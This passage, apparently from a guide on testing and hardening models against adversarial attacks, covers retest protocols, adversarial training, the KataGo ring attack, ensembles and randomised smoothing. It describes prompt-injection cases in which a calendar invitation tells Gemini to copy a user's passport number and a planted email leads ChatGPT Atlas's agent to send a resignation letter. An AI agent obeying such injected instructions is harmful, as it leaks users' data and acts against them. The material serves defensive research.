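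All the estimates cover usage fees for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools and uses only attacks fixed in advance. Timm and colleagues left out methods that repeatedly adjust an attack in response to the model's answers because these cost too much to run at this scale, though they can work especially well against the most robust models. The zeros for Claude and GPT are therefore good evidence that these models resist common, ready-made jailbreaks, but weak evidence that they would resist a patient specialist. The launch post describes the result as "not a certificate of safety".

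The cost of an attack is a useful measure when, after the fix, it exceeds what a likely attacker stands to gain. Many attackers want money, and a fraudster who expects to gain $500 will not knowingly spend $14,000 to get it. Athalye and colleagues would object to treating cost as robustness at all. They are right that a defence has not made the model more robust if it only makes an attack take ten seconds instead of one.

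An attacker may also need to find a bypass only once. Suppose that after the mail provider's fix, a skilled person needs 80 hours to find new text that fools the filter, but can then prepare each file in under an hour, as before. The fix delays the first file without slowing down later ones. The retest should therefore record the effort needed to find a bypass separately from the effort needed to reuse it.

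### A retest protocol

Before testing, the owner and the red team should write down what the fix is supposed to achieve, as a claim that a test could disprove. The mail provider might claim that an outsider who knows how the new filter works, and can send files to their own account, will get fewer than 1% of altered files through. The owner and the red team should also agree on what counts as a success and which results would mean the fix needs more work. The retest then has five steps.

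1. **Replay the finding.** The red team runs its original 1,000 files through the old filter and then the new one. About 600 should still pass the old filter. If they don't, something in the test setup has changed and the new result means little. If many pass the new filter, the fix has failed and the other steps can wait.

2. **Vary it.** The red team keeps the method and changes everything else: the source of the added text, the amount, the file format and the malicious document underneath. It should also combine the method with other known techniques. At least 300 independent files would support a bound of 1%. The developers should not see these files beforehand, because they might tune the filter to them. The variations should also extend beyond the original setting. In FAR.AI's expert-chosen tests, Grok 4.3 had ten universal jailbreaks for biology and its successor, Grok 4.5, had none,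 but Grok 4.5 had as many as before, or more, in the other four domains. A retest confined to biology would have looked like a complete success.

3. **Attack afresh.** People who did not build the fix receive a full description of it and a stated budget, such as two skilled testers for ten working days with 20,000 queries. The testers first confirm that their methods beat the old filter. They then record every approach they tried, including the failures, and the time and money spent before the first bypass. If they find none, the result is "no bypass within this budget". For a high-stakes system, a second team should repeat the exercise with full access to the model, to get closer to the worst case.

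4. **Measure normal performance.** The provider runs the new filter alongside the old one on live mail, without letting it block anything, and checks a sample of the files on which the two disagree. A small test set will not do. No false alarms in 3,000 harmless files would still be compatible with a false positive rate of 0.1%, which is 999 blocked attachments a day. The provider also needs to check that the new filter still catches ordinary malware. For language models, the equivalent is to measure refusals of harmful and harmless requests together, as the index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) does. Carlini and colleagues note that when attacks are rare and do little harm, any loss of normal accuracy may be unacceptable.

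5. **Keep the attacks.** Every file that ever worked, including those from the third step, goes into a regression set, a collection that the provider runs against each new version of the filter. Timm and colleagues recommend turning successful jailbreaks into reusable templates, so that later tests cover more than the exact wording. Cisco (2026), which sells AI security products, suggests blocking a deployment if results worsen for the top three attack procedures and content types. Part of the set should stay hidden from the people who train the model. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests on language models, keeps its test items private for this reason.

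The regression set is a static test, so it can show that an old weakness has come back but can't rule out new ones. The mail provider can run it automatically on every update. The fresh attack takes people and time, and the provider should repeat it whenever the defence itself changes or someone publishes a new way of attacking similar filters.

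## What does retraining fix, and what does it cost?

Attacks that once worked can also serve as training data. The mail provider has 600 altered files that got past its old filter, and it knows that all of them are malicious. It can label them, add them to the training data and retrain the filter. This takes little extra work because the red team has already made the files. But, as the toy filter showed, a filter that catches all the stored files may still miss a malicious document once an attacker adds two more pages of prose to it.

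Adversarial training replaces the fixed collection of attacks with a process that keeps producing new ones. During training, a program attacks the current model, the model learns from the correctly labeled results, and the program then attacks the updated model. If adding two more pages of prose gets a document past the filter, documents with two more pages soon appear in the training data.

### Training against the worst permitted change

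Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this process as a single objective. Ordinary training looks for model settings θ that make the average loss small. The loss L(θ, x, y) is a number that grows as the model's answer for an input x gets further from the right answer y. Adversarial training looks for

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

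where S is the set of changes the attacker may make and δ is one of them. The inner part, the maximum, is the attacker's problem of finding the permitted change that hurts the model most. The outer part, the minimum, is the owner's problem of choosing settings for which even that change does little harm.

In the toy filter, suppose S lets the attacker add up to thirty pages. For a malicious document with one script and two pages, the worst permitted change is to add all thirty. With the original weight of 0.1 per page, the padded document scores −2.1 and gets through. Training on such documents lowers the weight, say to 0.03, and the same document then scores 0.14. The filter now catches any one-script document of up to 36 pages.

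An attacker who adds 35 pages instead of 30 still gets through, because S did not include that change. Retraining also raised the score of a harmless 20-page form with one script from −0.9 to 0.5, so the filter now blocks it.

For a neural network, nobody can calculate the worst change exactly. Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), a search that follows the gradient in small steps without leaving the permitted set. One update of the model goes as follows:

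1. Take a batch of training examples and shift each one by a random permitted amount.
2. Calculate how the loss would change with each feature, and move every feature a small step in the direction that raises the loss.
3. If an example has left the permitted set, move it back to the edge.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the search has taken K steps.
5. Adjust the model to reduce its loss on the altered examples, using the original labels.

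The next batch goes through the same steps against the adjusted model.

If the loss were small for every permitted change, no permitted attack could succeed. Training uses only the changes that PGD finds, so its protection depends heavily on how good the search is. Mądry and colleagues tested the search by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points for each of a handful of images. The final losses were very similar, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that a model that resists PGD will resist any attack that relies on gradients alone and stays within the permitted changes. The 2019 review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* cites later work in which PGD training protected mainly against the types of attack used in training.

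The mail provider would have to replace the gradient steps, because a PDF file altered that way is unlikely to open. It needs a program that adds text and formatting to a malicious file, checks that the file still works, and keeps the version with the lowest score. It can leave the harmless files unchanged, since hardly anyone wants a harmless file to look like malware.

### What each attack step costs

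Each attack step involves running the batch forwards through the network and then backwards to get the gradient, which takes about as much computing as an ordinary update of the model. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) explain in *Adversarial Training for Free!* that adversarial training with K attack steps per update therefore takes roughly K + 1 times as much computing as normal training. With seven steps, that would be eight times as much. In their comparison on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, seven-step training took 5,418 minutes and normal training took 780, a factor of about seven.

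For the mail provider, building the altered files may take longer than training on them. If it has 200,000 malicious files and the program builds ten altered versions of each at a tenth of a second per version, one pass through the data takes about 56 hours on a single machine. Training usually needs many passes.

Shafahi and colleagues found a way to avoid most of the extra work. A single backward pass can supply two gradients, one for improving the model and one for improving the attack. Their "free" method uses both, repeats each batch several times so the attack can build up, and reduces the number of passes through the data proportionally. With eight repeats, training took 785 minutes and the model classified 46.8% of attacked photographs correctly, compared with 45.8% for seven-step training. On ordinary photographs, its accuracy was 86.0%, compared with 87.3%. More recently, *Defense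 That Attacks* (2025) used the method to train its robust models.

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, found that training on a one-step attack could work if the step began from a random point. Researchers had long dismissed such attacks as too weak to train on. One pass of this training takes about as much computation as two normal ones. *Dynamic Efficient Adversarial Training Guided by Gradient Magnitude* (2021) reports 20 million gradient calculations for a one-step method and 80 million for seven-step training, as the K + 1 rule predicts. The fastest run by Wong and colleagues took six minutes and produced a model with 45% accuracy under attack.

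Most of their speed came from general techniques for faster training, which also speed up the slower methods. The table gives their results when every method used those techniques. The step lengths are multiples of the largest change the attacker may make.

| Training method | Normal accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step, no random start | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12 |
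| One step, random start | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12 |
| One step of 1.25 times the limit, random start | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12 |
| One step of twice the limit, random start | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12 |
| "Free", eight repeats | 78.38% | 46.18% | 21 |
| Seven steps | 82.46% | 50.69% | 69 |

In this comparison, seven-step PGD training gave 4.6 percentage points more accuracy under attack than the best one-step run, although Wong and colleagues describe one-step training as just as effective. The slower method seems clearly worth it when training takes an hour, but if training takes months, the owner may have to accept lower accuracy under attack.

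The two zeros are more worrying. Wong and colleagues call this failure catastrophic overfitting. The model learns to resist the single-step attack used in training but has no defence against an attack that takes several smaller steps. Normal accuracy doesn't reveal the problem, and one of the two models that failed completely has the highest normal accuracy in the table.

A random start does not reliably prevent the collapse. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) shows that a random start fails when larger changes to the input are permitted. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), it only delayed the collapse from about the 20th pass through the data to the 70th. Researchers have since proposed several remedies, but *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) argues that these do not adequately explain why the collapse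 happens. Owners who use a one-step method should therefore run a strong multi-step attack on a small sample after every pass and keep the last version that withstood it.

### Robustness and normal accuracy

RobustBench, a public leaderboard for image classifiers, makes it possible to compare the results of different training methods. It tests models with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that includes both white-box and black-box methods. On CIFAR-10, the attacker may change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The leader in April 2026 was a model from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. These are some of the entries at that time:

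| Model | Normal accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Shafahi and colleagues ("free") | 86.11% | 41.47% |
| Wong and colleagues (one step) | 83.34% | 43.21% |
| Mądry and colleagues (seven steps) | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The best model correctly classifies about 94 of every 100 photographs, but an attacker can change its answer on 20 of those 94, an attack success rate of about 21%. That is still a high rate, given that researchers have worked for years on this toy problem with tiny pictures and ten categories. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories, the best RobustBench entry correctly classifies 75.22% of ordinary photographs and 42.66% of attacked ones.

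Outsiders, who don't have a copy of the model, do much worse against these models. Mądry and colleagues' seven-step model was 87.3% accurate on ordinary photographs. Attacks built on an ordinary network of the same design reduced its accuracy only to about 86%. Attacks built on a separately hardened copy reduced it to 64%, and attacks on the model itself reduced it to 46%. These results are encouraging for the mail provider, whose attackers don't have a copy of the filter, but the tests did not include outsiders who send in many files and learn from the responses.

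Robust models lose some normal accuracy because they stop relying on clues that help with ordinary files, such as the page count in the toy filter. The owner can choose how much accuracy to give up. In experiments by Shafahi and colleagues, training on each batch twice gave 91.5% normal accuracy and 33.9% accuracy under attack, while training on each batch eight times gave 86.0% and 46.8%.

A larger model loses less accuracy from adversarial retraining. When Mądry and colleagues trained a very small network against a strong attack, it gave the same answer for every input, although it could learn the task from ordinary examples.

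The leaderboard's current top model is only 1.1 percentage points less accurate on ordinary photographs than the table's normally trained model, compared with 7.6 points for Mądry and colleagues' model. The 1.1-point gap understates the loss because the normally trained model is fairly small. Bartoldson and colleagues put the best accuracy on ordinary photographs without adversarial training at about 100%, which would make the gap closer to 6 points.

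The improvement also required 300 million artificial training images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. Because training used a ten-step attack, each update took nine times as much computation as a normal one.

If the false positive rate rose by 1.1 percentage points, the mail provider would block almost 11,000 more harmless attachments a day, although image accuracy can't be converted directly into a false positive rate.

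More computing power will not close the gap either, according to Bartoldson and colleagues. They predict, based on hundreds of training runs, that accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 will level off at about 90%. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the processors they consider.

They then looked at the 2,629 attacked photographs that had fooled their best model. Three members of the research team and GPT-4, a language model, tried to name what each picture showed. The researchers concluded that 727 were no longer valid examples, because the attack had made the object unrecognisable or turned it into something else. Without those pictures, the model's accuracy under attack is 79.49%. Only three people reviewed the pictures, but the check is worth copying. If the mail provider's program breaks a malicious file while altering it, and the provider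 still labels the result malicious, it trains its filter to block harmless files.

### Nine rounds of attack and retraining in Go

An image classifier usually goes through adversarial training once, against one type of attack, but a red team is more likely to come back with a new attack after every fix. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) studies that situation in the board game Go.

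KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, plays far better than any human. Earlier researchers had trained an attacking program that beat it in 97% of games but loses to human amateurs. KataGo would surround one of the attacker's groups with a large ring of stones, fail to detect that the ring was in danger, and lose the ring.

Tseng and colleagues expected Go to be a favourable case for defence. The attacker can only make legal moves, the defender is already superhuman, and playing well against attackers does not in principle conflict with playing well in general. People can also easily learn to counter the ring attack by capturing the group inside the ring first.

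In December 2022, KataGo's developer did the equivalent of adding the 600 files and began starting a small share of training games from hand-written positions based on the attack. The improved program never lost to the original attacker. Tseng and colleagues then trained that attacker further against the improved program, and its win rate rose from 0% to 92% with only a slight variant of the old strategy. The developer added positions from new attacks in February 2024, and the researchers trained another attacker that beat the updated program.

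Their own defence was closer to adversarial training. In each round, they trained KataGo on games against the latest attacker (18%) and against itself (the rest), then trained the attacker against the new KataGo. After nine rounds, the final KataGo beat all the attackers from earlier rounds. They also trained new attackers against this final version.

KataGo plays better when it searches further ahead. The search is counted in "visits" per move, and KataGo needs only about 64 to play at a superhuman level. The table shows some of the attacks on retrained versions.

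| Defence | New attack | KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's computing as share of defender's | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written positions, to December 2023 | A different trick, without a ring | 512 | 6% | 91% |
| Hand-written positions, to May 2024 | A larger ring | 65,536 | 9% | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, by the ninth attacker | 65,536 | 26% | 42% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, by a separately trained attacker | 512 | under 5% | 81% |

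The last row is the most damaging for the defence, because that attacker had never played any of the intermediate versions. The share of under 5% needs care, because it compares the attack with all the computing that went into the defended program, including KataGo's original training. The nine-round version had used about 6,600 more days of work on a V100 graphics processor than the KataGo version it started from. The new attack took 1,401 days, about a fifth of that. It won only 4% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits, but the ninth attacker still won 59% at that setting, so the extra search did not make the program safe.

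Retraining also seems to have made KataGo weaker in ordinary play. The nine-round version lost 66% of its games against the version it started from, with 4,096 visits each. Tseng and colleagues accepted this risk by using a higher share of games against attackers than KataGo's developer did.

Variants of the ring attack kept working, apparently because the retrained program had learned to recognise many particular rings but not the general rule that a ring can be captured. It still beat the old attackers, so it had not lost what it learned earlier. The successful variants differed in the size and position of the ring and in the stones inside it. These differences are subtle to a person and hardly change the right response, but what the network had learned about one kind of ring did not carry over smoothly to the next.

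KataGo's developer had suggested that the program was vulnerable because its type of neural network evaluates groups of stones from local patterns. Tseng and colleagues tested this by training a Go program that used a vision transformer instead. After further training, the ring attack beat this program in 78% of games. They now suspect the cause is training a program mainly against itself. An opponent with the same blind spot will never exploit it, so the program gets little practice correcting it. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it directly.

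Defending against a known attack took little computing throughout. Finding the next attack took 18 times as much computing as training the defence, which limited how many different attacks the program could learn from. Tseng and colleagues think a large enough collection of attacks might eventually produce a robust Go program, and they propose looking for ways to generate varied attacks with less computing.

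### Gemini and the calendar invitation

The best-documented case for language models is Google's Gemini. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of whether hidden instructions could make the model leak private information. In one scenario, the user asks Gemini to summarise a meeting invitation. The invitation contains instructions to copy the user's passport number from earlier in the conversation into the event's description, where the attacker can read it.

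Google DeepMind built the training data for Gemini 2.5 in three steps. Its researchers first generated a wide range of conversations involving different tools and kinds of private information. They then used automated attacks to produce thousands of successful injections, which they inserted into the conversations. Finally, they generated an answer for each conversation that ignored the injection and did what the user asked. To get these answers, they explicitly warned the model about private information and discarded any answer that still followed the attacker's instructions.

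They first tested the new model on 1,799 prompts with stored attacks that they had built against Gemini 2.0. The attack success rate fell from 92% on the old model to 18% on the new one. They then ran adaptive tests, with new injections built against Gemini 2.5 itself:

| Attack method | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
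| Actor Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

Retraining lowered the attack success rate by 47 percentage points on average. But an attacker can choose the method that works best. In the calendar scenario that was TAP, and retraining did very little against it. TAP writes its injections in ordinary language and needed 2,160 queries to find a good one.

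The training data included the email tool but not the calendar. That cannot be the whole explanation, because Beam Search, which produces strings of random-looking text, failed completely with the calendar too. The model apparently learned to resist strange text in any setting but persuasive text only in some. Shi and colleagues add that a more capable model may also be better at following an attacker's instructions, which probably offset part of the benefit. The two generations of Gemini being compared also differ in much besides this training.

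They then combined the retrained model with a simple instruction, placed after the retrieved text, not to reveal private information. TAP's success rate in the calendar scenario dropped from 94.6% to 6.2%. Most of that improvement came from the instruction, since Gemini 2.0 with the same instruction had a rate of 10.8%. The retraining may account for the remaining 4.6 points, which is still a worthwhile reduction.

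One drawback of the warning is that users sometimes want the model to pass on private information, for example to a travel agent. Shi and colleagues also suspect that the warning works better in their simple one-step scenarios than against more complicated attacks. They recommend protection at several levels, including designs that separate trusted instructions from untrusted data.

They also saw no noticeable loss of general quality. At launch, the retrained model, Gemini 2.5, scored 1392 on LMArena, a leaderboard where people vote for the better of two answers, which put it level with other top models. This is good evidence that adversarial training need not ruin a language model, but weaker evidence that the training did no harm at all, because the score isn't a comparison with an otherwise identical model that skipped it. A slight reluctance to act on legitimate instructions in an email,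 for example, might not show up in such votes.

The loss may be smaller here than for image classifiers. A user who wants a summary rarely needs the model to obey instructions hidden in the document, so ignoring them removes little that was useful. DeepMind also kept the corrected answers close to what the model would normally write. But these arguments don't settle the question. Tseng and colleagues saw no fundamental conflict between robustness and strength in Go, yet their retrained program still lost most of its games against its predecessor.

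### Retraining as a continuous process

If each round of training leaves openings for new attacks, a developer can try to speed up the rounds. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes this approach for Atlas, a web browser with an agent that can read pages, click and type for the user. The company used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attacks, to train a language model to attack the agent.

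The attacker sends a proposed injection to a simulator, which returns a full record of the agent's simulated reasoning and actions. The attacker uses that record to improve the injection before trying again. In one successful attack, a planted email instructed the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent found the email and sent the resignation letter instead.

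OpenAI trains the next version of the agent on new attacks of this kind, focusing on those that the current version fails to resist. In December 2025, the company reported that it had released one such version to all Atlas users. It also uses the attack records to improve monitoring and other safeguards outside the model.

OpenAI's attacker has an advantage over outsiders because it can see the agent's private reasoning. This makes the company more likely to find a weakness first, although an outsider needs only one that the company has missed. OpenAI expects that prompt injection will probably never be fully solved. Its post is evidence that a large developer can run such a loop on a live product, but it gives no attack success rates before or after the update, so it provides little evidence of how much safer the loop makes the product.

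### Scheduling a retraining project

An owner who decides to retrain should plan for attack generation, training, regression tests and a staged release. Training was a small fraction of the computing in the Go study, though people tend to think of it as the whole job.

Generating attacks starts with deciding which changes to permit, the S in the objective. For the mail provider, S might include any added text, formatting or metadata that leaves the malicious script working. If S is too narrow, attackers can use changes it leaves out, and if it is too broad, the filter has to ignore too many useful clues. The provider then has to build a program that alters the files and check that the altered files still work. It should also keep one or two whole families of attacks out of training and use them for testing. DeepMind did this with tools when it kept the calendar out of Gemini's training data,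 and it might otherwise have missed the 94.6%.

Retraining may take several attempts, since the owner has to find an acceptable balance between robustness and accuracy on normal inputs. Continuing from the existing model often makes more sense than starting again, and both Tseng and colleagues and DeepMind did this. The attack steps then add computation only to the additional training. Old attacks should stay in the data alongside the new ones so that the model keeps its resistance to them.

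Regression tests come next, and they must use files that were not used in training. If the provider trained the new filter on the 600 altered files, catching them proves almost nothing. The rest of the retest protocol also applies, including the fresh attack. A second round of training is normal, so the schedule should leave time for one in case that attack succeeds.

In a staged release, the provider first uses the new filter on a small share of the mail and keeps the old one ready in case it has to switch back. With 1% of the mail, the new filter checks about 10,000 attachments a day. If it wrongly blocks an extra 0.1% of the harmless ones, that is about ten a day instead of the 999 in a full release. The provider has time to find the cause before the problem affects everyone.

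The same 1% would contain an altered malicious file only about once every two days, so even a month without incidents provides almost no evidence of whether the filter now stops the attack.

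## Does combining several models help?

However carefully the mail provider retrains its filter, an attacker still has only one model to fool. The provider could instead run three models on every attachment and follow the majority. Suppose an altered file fools each model 10% of the time and the models fail independently. The file gets through if it fools at least two of them, and the probability of that is

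3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

So the vote cuts the attack success rate from 10% to 2.8%. Five such models would cut it to 0.9%.

Nearly all of this improvement comes from assuming that the models fail independently. If the three models fail on exactly the same files, the vote changes nothing and 10% of altered files still get through. Suppose each model fails on 10% of altered files, but 5% of altered files fool every model and the other failures are independent. Three models then let 5.8% through, and adding more models cannot bring the rate below 5%.

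A majority vote can even let more malicious files through. The red team's files got past the provider's filter 60% of the time. If three independent models were each that weak, a majority vote would let 64.8% through, because voting magnifies any error that each model makes more than half the time. Blocking a file whenever any of the three models flags it would reduce the rate to 21.6%. But if each model also wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless files, independently of the others, this rule would block about 3,000 harmless attachments a day, compared with 999 for a single model and about three for a majority vote.

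### Why models fail together

Failures overlap because models trained on similar data tend to rely on the same easily faked clues, so an attack built on one model can transfer to another. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) measured this transfer on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. A standard network called Inception v3 misclassified 22.0% of ordinary photographs. Photographs altered to fool a different network, Inception v4, raised that error rate to 43.8%, and photographs altered to fool Inception v3 itself raised it to 69.6%.

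Attacks built on one model often transfer to others, but far from always. Tramèr and colleagues noted in their 2020 study of adaptive attacks that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half of the time. An ensemble would be a decent defence if attackers could only build an attack on one model and hope it worked on the others.

An ensemble turns several scores into one decision, so it is in effect a larger model, and an attacker who knows about it can search for changes that lower the combined score. Suppose the provider runs three versions of the toy filter. One subtracts 0.1 for each page of text, as before, another subtracts 0.1 for each picture, and the third subtracts 0.1 for each link. Twelve pages are enough to get a one-script document past the page-counting filter alone. If the provider averages the three scores, the attacker needs a total of 34 pages, pictures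 and links, in any mixture. If the filters vote, twelve pages and twelve pictures are enough, because they get the document past two of the three filters.

The ensemble made the attacker add two or three times as much material. This is a favourable case because no two filters share a clue the attacker can fake. If all three filters counted pages, twelve pages would fool them all.

The same approach works on real networks. Tramèr and colleagues tested one defence that took a majority vote among three networks with different numerical precision. They ran an ordinary gradient attack on the average of the three networks' probabilities, although the defence itself didn't use an average. The attack reduced accuracy to 1.5%.

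### Adding up weak defences

Perhaps defences that are weak alone become strong together if each covers what the others miss. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested three such combinations against an attacker with full knowledge of them:

- **Feature squeezing** makes two simplified copies of an image, one with fewer colour levels and one with smoothed pixels. It flags the image if the model's answers for the different versions disagree too much.
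- **Specialists** adds classifiers that each know only some of the classes to one that knows them all. The designers expected an attack to split the vote.
- **Three detectors** combines three separately designed detectors and flags an image if any of them does.

The researchers beat all three. They measured how much they had to change an image by squaring the change to each pixel value (on a scale from 0 to 1), adding up the squares and taking the square root.

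| Combination | Images | Average change needed without it | Average change needed against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | Handwritten digits | 1.38 | 4.76 |
| Feature squeezing | Small photographs | 0.214 | 0.601 |
| Specialists | Handwritten digits | 1.38 | 2.50 |
| Three detectors | Small photographs | 0.11 | 0.18 |

The combinations forced the attacker to make changes 1.6 to 3.4 times as large, but He and colleagues describe even these changes as small. Having to change three times as much would also do little to hinder an attacker who can freely add text to a malicious document.

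In its designers' tests, feature squeezing told attacked digits from ordinary ones with 99.74% accuracy, but those attacks took no account of the defence. In the retest, He and colleagues found a successful attack for every image they tried. Altered photographs had an average disagreement score of 0.168, compared with 0.225 for real ones, so they looked less suspicious. Evading the whole combination also took a smaller change than the 0.945 needed to evade colour reduction alone.

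Much of the three detectors' failure came from transfer, meaning that an image built to evade one detector also evaded another. This happened between 18% and 96% of the time. One detector missed 92% of the images built to evade one of the other two and 96% of those built to evade the other, so it added very little to the combination.

### Training on attacks from other models

An owner can also use several models during training and deploy only one, as Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues proposed. In each round of adversarial training, the attacks come either from the model being trained or from one of several fixed models. The model being trained can't weaken the fixed models' attacks, which makes catastrophic overfitting less likely.

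"Ensemble Adversarial Training: Attacks and Defenses" tested a large image classifier, Inception ResNet v2, with attacks transferred from models not used in training. The worst of these attacks caused errors on 44.4% of photographs after ordinary training, 34.5% after standard adversarial training and 27.0% after ensemble adversarial training. On unaltered photographs, the error rate was 20.2% after ensemble adversarial training and 19.6% after ordinary training. The ensemble-trained model came first among 70 entries in the opening round of a 2017 competition on adversarial examples.

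Better transfer attacks soon removed most of the benefit. In *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* (2019), an attack made three models trained this way misclassify 78% to 85% of images. The attack was built without using those models, by targeting four ordinary networks together and averaging over slightly shifted copies of each image. A later revision of *Ensemble Adversarial Training* reports an attack that reduces the competition model's accuracy to 22%, compared with the 73% implied by the original tests.

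Attackers evidently benefit from ensembles too. The best attack built on a single network fooled the competition model 59.5% of the time, while the one built on four networks fooled it 78.0% of the time. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a review of transfer attacks, finds that attacks built on several models consistently work best against convolutional networks, the traditional type of image model, but transfer less predictably to transformers.

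The competition results also show why average accuracy over many attacks is a poor guide. The winner was 95.3% accurate on average but only 11.8% accurate against some attacks. Another entry, which randomly altered each image before passing it to the model from Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, was at least 53.6% accurate against every submitted attack.

*Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) reports a similar pattern for deepfake detectors. Adversarial training with one strong attack reduced the attack success rate from 99.6% to 20.2% in one setting, and adding attacks from more methods and models reduced it further. The added attacks helped less on images from a different dataset.

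The mail provider can still add this to retraining with little extra work. Many of its attackers will probably rely on transfer, so it can build some of its training files against two or three other detectors. It then runs a single filter, so users see no extra delay. The provider shouldn't expect the measured improvement to hold against new attack methods.

### Making the members disagree

If the members of an ensemble are too similar, an owner can train them to differ. They should all still give the right answer, so Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, encouraged disagreement only about the wrong answers. Given a picture of a dog, two networks might both assign 70% to "dog", while one divides the rest among car, frog and ship and the other among plane, truck and cat. An attack that pushes one network towards "frog" should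 then have less effect on the other.

During training, the ensemble earns a bonus of

α × (entropy of the combined prediction) + β × log(diversity)

Entropy measures how widely the ensemble spreads its probability over the classes, and α and β set the weight of each part. For two networks, diversity is 0 if they divide the probability they give the wrong classes in the same proportions, and 1 if they put it on entirely different wrong classes. Without the entropy part, the networks could satisfy the training objective by giving the wrong classes almost no probability.

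With three networks, the method lowered the error rate on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs from 6.78% to 6.56%, although each network got worse individually. It also appeared to double accuracy under a PGD attack, from 23.4% to 48.4%.

Tramèr and colleagues also retested an ensemble in 2020 whose members each answer a different yes-or-no question about the image. Each class has its own pattern of answers, and the system picks the class with the closest pattern, so a few wrong answers should not matter. A 2024 proposal called "Ensemble everything everywhere" builds an ensemble from a single network. It feeds in noisy copies of the image at several resolutions, reads predictions from several layers of the network, and combines them with a rule that ignores the most extreme scores. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues retested it in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere"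 Defense* (2024).

| Ensemble | Images | Accuracy in the earlier attack tests | Accuracy in the retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforced diversity | CIFAR-10 | 48.4% | 0% |
| Yes-or-no questions | CIFAR-10 | 57% | under 5% |
| "Ensemble everything everywhere" | CIFAR-10 | 61.8% | 10.9% |
| "Ensemble everything everywhere" | CIFAR-100 | 47.9% | 13.6% |

The enforced-diversity test allowed only about a third as much change per colour value as the other tests, which makes its result of zero accuracy more striking. Pang and colleagues had stopped their PGD attack after ten small steps. Making the steps three times as large reduced accuracy from 48% to 26%, and taking 250 of them reduced it to 10%. Repeated attempts and a different type of attack reduced it to zero.

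The defense proposed in "Ensemble everything everywhere" failed against a slightly cleverer attack. Its combining rule hid the gradient, so Zhang and colleagues replaced the rule with a plain average, attacked that version and used the resulting adversarial examples against the original defense. They tested the publicly released code, whereas the paper's claim of 72% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 relied partly on larger models whose code was not public.

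The first version of Zhang and colleagues' report was wrong because a bug let their attack change images by up to ten times the permitted amount. Stanislav Fort, who had co-developed the defence, found the bug. Zhang and colleagues now recommend saving the altered images and checking them with a separate, dedicated program. A red team that retests a mail filter should likewise save its altered files and check separately that each one still works.

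*Learning from Peers* (2025) and *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) list several of the many other proposed ways to make members differ. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) reports that limiting how quickly each member's output can change made each member more robust alone but also made the members more alike, so attacks transferred between them more easily. It proposes a training method that reduces this effect, and reports better robustness against black-box attacks. According to the paper, most ensemble defences either need a lot of computing or considerably reduce accuracy.

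There is less evidence from security applications, and it is no more encouraging. In *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026), a study of systems that detect network intrusions, three ways of combining models all worked well on ordinary traffic. Under transferred attacks, the ensembles averaged a balanced accuracy of 0.87, lower than that of some individual models. Combining a good model with weaker ones can evidently reduce accuracy. *CARE* (2024), which reviews earlier work on security classifiers, concludes that it remains unclear whether ensembles make a system more robust.

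### A vote with a guarantee

Randomised smoothing is a vote that comes with a mathematical guarantee. The system adds random noise to an input, records the model's answer, repeats this many times with fresh noise, and returns the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far an attacker can move the input without changing the result. In its simplest form, the guaranteed distance is

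R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p is the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning answer, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. If σ is 0.5 and p is 0.9, then Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and R is 0.64.

The noisy copies form a cloud around the input. If the attacker moves the input a distance d, the cloud moves with it, but the old and new clouds still overlap. In the worst case, the winning answer's share of the vote drops from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ). A move of 0.3 therefore leaves it with at least 75%. At 0.64, its share could fall to 50%, and another answer might win. This bound holds for every attack because the proof doesn't depend on how the attacker chose the move.

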